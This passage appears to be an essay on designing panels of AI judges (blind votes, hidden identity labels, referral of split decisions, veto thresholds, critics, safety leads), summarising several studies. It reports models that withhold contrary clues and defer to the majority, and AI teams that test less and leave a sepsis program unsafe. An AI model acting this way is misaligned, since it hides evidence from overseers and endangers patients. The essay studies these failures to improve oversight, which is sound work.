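Shu also examined when to bring in outside evidence, in this case whether a program passed a fixed fifth of its test cases. Shu replaced one judge's vote with this result, trying each of the seven judges in turn on 291 programs. With the blind votes, the replacement changed the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials, each time from wrong to right. It changed no decisions with the votes from any later round. Shu concludes that such checks should come before judges see one another's verdicts.

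Much of this result is arithmetic, since replacing one vote can change the outcome only in a four-to-three split, and debate had removed nearly all of those. The eight corrections came from two programs. On all 98 programs with four-to-three blind votes, the replacement raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points, but the margin of error includes zero. A designer who had stored the blind votes could run the tests after the debate and still see which programs had divided the panel.

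How the panel uses a test result probably matters more than when it gets the result. In another trial, Shu let the tests overrule the panel after the debate, however the judges had split. The published rates imply that this changed three verdicts, two for the worse. The experiment counts any program that fails a test as faulty, so both mistakes must have been faulty programs that the judges had rejected but that passed the partial tests. A failed test should therefore block a program even if all seven judges approve it, but passing a fifth of the tests shouldn't outweigh several judges who have found a bug.

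### Control what members see

Hiding names is an obvious precaution, but it isn't enough. Shu's judges saw unsigned verdicts in random order and converged anyway.

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) hid from models which answer was their own. Five copies of a model debated, and each saw its own last answer and one peer's. With the usual labels, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that disagreed with its peer on medical exam questions adopted the peer's answer 80 per cent of the time and kept its own 19 per cent of the time. Without the labels, it adopted the peer's answer 51 per cent of the time and kept its own 49 per cent of the time. Since the copies were equally good, a model that judged only the content should on average favour neither answer. The labels pushed models towards the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

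In the same test, removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than useful ones. The model gave up a right answer for its peer's wrong one 64.3 per cent less often, and corrected a wrong answer 14.9 per cent less often. But when panel members differ in ability, labels may help show whom to trust.

This finding is compatible with that of Ni and Zou, who made three of four models give in more often by hiding their earlier answers. Choi and colleagues kept the earlier answers visible and removed only the labels saying whose they were. Together, the two results suggest keeping each member's earlier answer in the prompt without its label. The benefit is probably smaller on a large panel, such as one of seven, where a lone dissenter sees its own answer once and the opposing answer six times.

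#### Hiding the count

A designer could go further and let members share reasons but not verdicts, so that nobody can count votes. When Kaesberg and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, accuracy on the StrategyQA reasoning questions fell from 58.3 to 51.9 per cent, and the members' final answers became more alike. The model may have struggled to argue without stating a conclusion. The opposite restriction, which let members see one another's solutions but not discuss them, had raised accuracy.

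A panel can also hide the count by showing each member only one peer. In the mathematical model of Mansuri and colleagues, a correct minority can die out because each member compares its belief with the majority of at least three visible statements. When a member sees only one peer, no other statements can outweigh a correct one, and the critical rate of hidden dissent disappears. However, each member also sees fewer arguments.

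Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, train a small controller to choose which peers each model sees in each round, rewarding it when the final answer is right. They report higher accuracy with less text than in ordinary debates, but the training requires questions with known answers. The controller receives measures of how similar the members' conclusions and reasoning are, not the arguments themselves, so it can learn which patterns of disagreement tend to precede an error, but not whether a particular dissenter has a good point.

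Display controls can't help if members see good dissent and ignore it. Mansuri and colleagues found that models that reason at length before answering often stated their disagreement but adopted the majority's answer more readily in private. They tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold contrary ones. Switching off the extended reasoning increased the gain from discussion. This result comes from puzzles where each member had different clues, so it isn't a reason to use weaker reasoning on ordinary questions.

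### Treat a hung panel as a result

A court can respond to a hung jury with a new trial. The designer of an AI panel has easier options, such as running more tests or asking a person. Whether to use them depends on how much effort a check takes, how much harm an error would do, and how often the panel is wrong.

In Shu's 600 blind votes, the majority was wrong on 34 of the 98 four-to-three votes and on 73 of the other 502. The table gives the total cost of checks and remaining errors, assuming that a check costs $10 and always finds the right verdict.

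| Cost of one wrong verdict | Check nothing | Check only the four-to-three votes | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,140 | $2,440 | $6,000 |
| $50 | $5,350 | $4,630 | $6,000 |
| $200 | $21,400 | $15,580 | $6,000 |

A check is generally worthwhile if its cost is less than the cost of an error times the chance of one. That chance is 35 per cent for close votes and 15 per cent for the rest, so checking close votes is worthwhile once an error costs 2.9 times as much as a check, and checking every vote is worthwhile once an error costs 6.9 times as much. Between those figures, the best policy is to check only the close votes.

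Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the two thresholds rise to about 4 and 22, which widens the range in which checking only close votes is worthwhile. This assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on both groups, but they may well be less accurate on the programs that divided the panel.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter trigger. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 label each case separately, and a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra, rules on any case where they disagree on any label. That may be affordable with three strong judges. Shu's seven judges were unanimous on only a quarter of the programs, so the same trigger would have sent the rest for a check. Using a fourth model also saves money, but it may repeat the panel's mistakes, especially as it comes from the same company as one of the judges. When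 He and colleagues had GPT-4o rule on split panels, it did more harm than good, although GPT-4o is much older than GPT-6 Astra.

The study also retries any request that fails or returns an invalid judgement, up to three attempts. Retrying is better than dropping the case, as Shu did, because the unreadable replies in Shu's experiment were concentrated on contested programs. If all three attempts fail, the designer can count the panel as hung.

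Referral misses any error that the trigger doesn't pick up, which was 73 of the 107 errors in Shu's blind vote. A designer can use part of the budget to check a random sample of the verdicts that weren't referred. This will catch few errors, but it shows how often the panel is wrong when it seems sure.

### Let a few dissenters block approval

When approving a bad output is much worse than rejecting a good one, the panel can let one objection block approval. Only approval then requires a unanimous vote, much as Oregon requires its juries to be unanimous only to convict.

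Suppose five judges each miss 30 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly object to 4 per cent of good ones, and their errors are independent. With a one-judge veto, a bad output gets through only if all five miss it, which has probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 per cent. But the veto also blocks every good output that at least one judge objects to, which is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5 per cent, of them. A majority rule lets through 16.3 per cent of bad outputs but blocks only 0.06 per cent of good ones.

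The results change if the judges share a blind spot. The middle columns below show the case where all five miss the same 10 or 20 per cent of bad outputs and err independently on the rest, with each judge still missing 30 per cent overall.

| Objections needed to block | Bad outputs missed, independent errors | Bad outputs missed, 10% blind spot | Bad outputs missed, 20% blind spot | Good outputs blocked |
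|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 10.9% | 20.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 (majority) | 16.3% | 16.9% | 21.3% | 0.06% |

The one-judge veto's advantage over a majority in catching bad outputs shrinks from 16 percentage points to 7 with the smaller blind spot and to just over 1 with the larger one, while it blocks as many good outputs as before. Requiring two objections looks much better here. With a 10 per cent blind spot, the share of bad outputs missed is less than one percentage point higher than under a one-judge veto, and the share of good outputs blocked falls from 18.5 per cent to 1.5. If the judges also tend to raise the same false alarms, a one-judge veto will block fewer good outputs than the table shows, but still at least the 4 per cent that a single judge would block.

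#### A four-vote veto among fourteen judges

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested vetoes on real judgements. Language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of those models. The experts found about 7.5 per cent of it invalid, for example because it suggested an incorrect fix. Fourteen models then judged the feedback. Most approved over 96 per cent of the valid items but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid ones.

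A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid items. Blocking any item that at least four judges objected to caught 30.9 per cent and still let through 95.5 per cent of the valid ones. In a batch of 1,000 items, 75 of them invalid, this veto would correctly block about 23 invalid items and wrongly block about 42 valid ones, so nearly two in three of the blocked items would be valid.

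A one-judge veto would have been far more disruptive. Only about 58 per cent of the valid items were recognised by all 14 judges, so a single objection could have blocked up to 42 per cent of them, though the true figure is somewhat lower because some judges returned no usable label. The veto would still have let through more than a quarter of the invalid items, because no judge caught them. If each judge had independently caught 20 per cent of the invalid items, only about 4 per cent would have got past all 14.

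Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the four-vote threshold that best estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The veto's largest error in that estimate was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for a majority. In the batch of 1,000, the 42 valid items the veto blocks nearly cancel out the 52 invalid ones it lets through, so its count of valid items is almost right. A threshold that gets this count right may not be the best one for blocking invalid items.

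For estimating the total, Jain and colleagues found a better method that doesn't need a veto. If a judge approves a share *v* of valid items and a share *m* of invalid ones, and a share *g* of all items is valid, it will approve a share

*P* = *gv* + (1 − *g*)*m*.

Anyone who knows *v* and *m* from labelled items can calculate *g* from the observed *P*. Fitting this equation to all the judges at once, with labelled feedback from five models, reduced the largest error on the sixth to an average of 1.2 points. The method corrects for lenient judges in comparisons between models, but it doesn't identify which items are bad.

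### Appoint a dissenter or a safety lead

If nobody on a panel objects, the designer can appoint a devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared three kinds of devil's advocate with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters stimulated better thinking in the rest of the group than any of the devil's advocates did. People may discount an objection if they know that someone has to make it.

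Designers of AI panels often appoint a critic. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), one model gives a verdict on an output, a second model is encouraged to reach a different one, and the first then makes the final decision. In *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), each critic is told to point out inaccuracies in another model's answer and isn't asked whether it agrees. The reasoning is that a model told to look for flaws is less likely to be agreeable. Such a critic will also tend to find fault with good answers, so its objection is weak evidence unless it identifies something that others can check.

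When Kaesberg and colleagues told all panel members to be critical, accuracy on StrategyQA rose only from 58.3 to 59.4 per cent, and not reliably. In a separate test, they asked members to accept or challenge a final answer. Members challenged 75 per cent of the wrong answers the researchers had planted and 99 per cent of the irrelevant ones. But when members challenged the panel's own answers, the replacement answers were no better on average, and slightly worse on the reasoning questions.

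Members were also less likely to challenge an answer after reading the discussion that led to it. On StrategyQA, this reduced challenges by 60 per cent. A critic should therefore probably read the answer before the transcript, if it reads the transcript at all. A panel that has stored its blind votes may not need to appoint a critic, because it can ask a member who really disagreed to argue against the answer.

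#### When everyone reviews and nobody is responsible

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting a team of models to catch its own safety failures. These teams built things rather than voting on a verdict as a panel does. In one task, a model acting as project manager divided the work of writing a program among eight models acting as programmers. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

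The instructions told the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000, and sending a patient home cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Meeting the 95 per cent goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average to $1,445 even with everyone else sent home. The researchers measured which goal the program favoured, using a single model that did the whole job as their standard.

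Teams built programs that were less safe than those built by single models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single model's. With two of the other models, the gap was 5 points or less.

Mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried having separate reviewers, fellow programmers, or the manager review the work, and no part could go ahead until its reviewer approved it. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Even telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help.

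They had more success when the manager named one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. Results improved further when the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. It includes a second task, where teams built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation but attract many views.

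| | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single model instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

Naming a safety lead alone made a large difference on sepsis but almost none on the recommender. Combining a safety lead with written requirements was the most reliable approach, although it still fell short of a single model on the recommender. The evidence therefore supports using both together, but is mixed for a safety lead alone.

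Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the failures largely to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to somebody else. Team members tested the finished program less often than single models did, and they were less likely to try to fix it when they saw it miss patients. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single models and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the recommender task. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them, so even the larger figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

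Unlike a devil's advocate, the safety lead has a specific thing to check and the power to fix it. An AI panel could copy this by making one member responsible for running the program or tracing each claim to its source. This suggestion extrapolates from team projects, and all of the results come from Claude models. The study also counts more caution as an improvement, but a safer sepsis program treats more healthy patients, and a hospital might not want to pay for that.

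### Publish the split and the reasons

Appellate judges usually decide by majority, and those who disagree can publish a dissent that later courts can draw on. In *Ramos*, for example, the Supreme Court adopted the conclusion of its 1972 dissenters.

Such successes are unusual. Epstein, Landes and Posner's study of American federal courts, *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), found that other courts rarely cite dissents and that majority opinions are longer when someone dissents. The majority may be answering the objection, which would improve the opinion, but difficult cases could also produce both dissents and long opinions. These findings don't show that publishing dissents makes decisions more accurate.

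An AI panel's dissent can be useful much sooner if it makes a claim that someone can test. If the panel reports "Five to two, and the two say that the program crashes on an empty list", a programmer knows what to try next. A confidence label, such as the "medium" that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a two-to-one split, doesn't include that claim. The panel should keep the dissent as it was written in the blind vote, because Wan and colleagues found that facts tend to drop out of models' messages as a discussion goes on. A reader should still check the claim, since Hao and colleagues found that a specific but false explanation misled models more often than a wrong answer given without an explanation.

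A record of every round would also show how the panel came to agree. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, propose several measures of this for debates on questions without a right answer, such as city planning. One of them, balance, is roughly

(1 − *C*ₘₐₓ / *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ) × (1 − *V* / (*T* − 2)),

where *C*ₜₒₜₐₗ is how much disagreement falls over the whole debate, *C*ₘₐₓ is the largest fall in a single round, *V* is how often disagreement switches between rising and falling, and *T* is the number of rounds. If disagreement falls by equal steps over five rounds, the score is 0.75. If it all disappears in one round, the score is 0.

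Pitre and colleagues report that their measures match human judgements of debates better than consensus does. On questions with known answers, debates with better scores also tended to reach correct answers. But a low balance score is only a reason to look more closely, because a panel that corrects a simple arithmetic error in one round also scores 0, and most of the dissenters who switched in Shu's first debate round had been wrong.

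### The case against protecting dissent

The main objection to all these designs is that most dissent is wrong, as it was in about three-quarters of the split panels that He and colleagues studied. A panel that protects every dissent will therefore spend much of its time on false alarms and delay good work, and people may learn to ignore its warnings.

The objection is strongest when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad and the five judges from the earlier example make independent errors. A one-judge veto would block all 10 bad outputs but also about 183 good ones. A two-judge veto would still block about 15 good outputs along with the 10 bad ones. If 100 of the 1,000 were bad, the two-judge veto would block about 97 bad outputs and only 13 good ones.

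The objection is much weaker against storing blind votes or publishing a split, since neither delays a decision. It is also weaker against referral than against a veto, because a check can clear a good output that a veto would reject. The check still takes work, but a designer can estimate how much in advance by running the panel on items with known answers and counting how many of its dissents were right.
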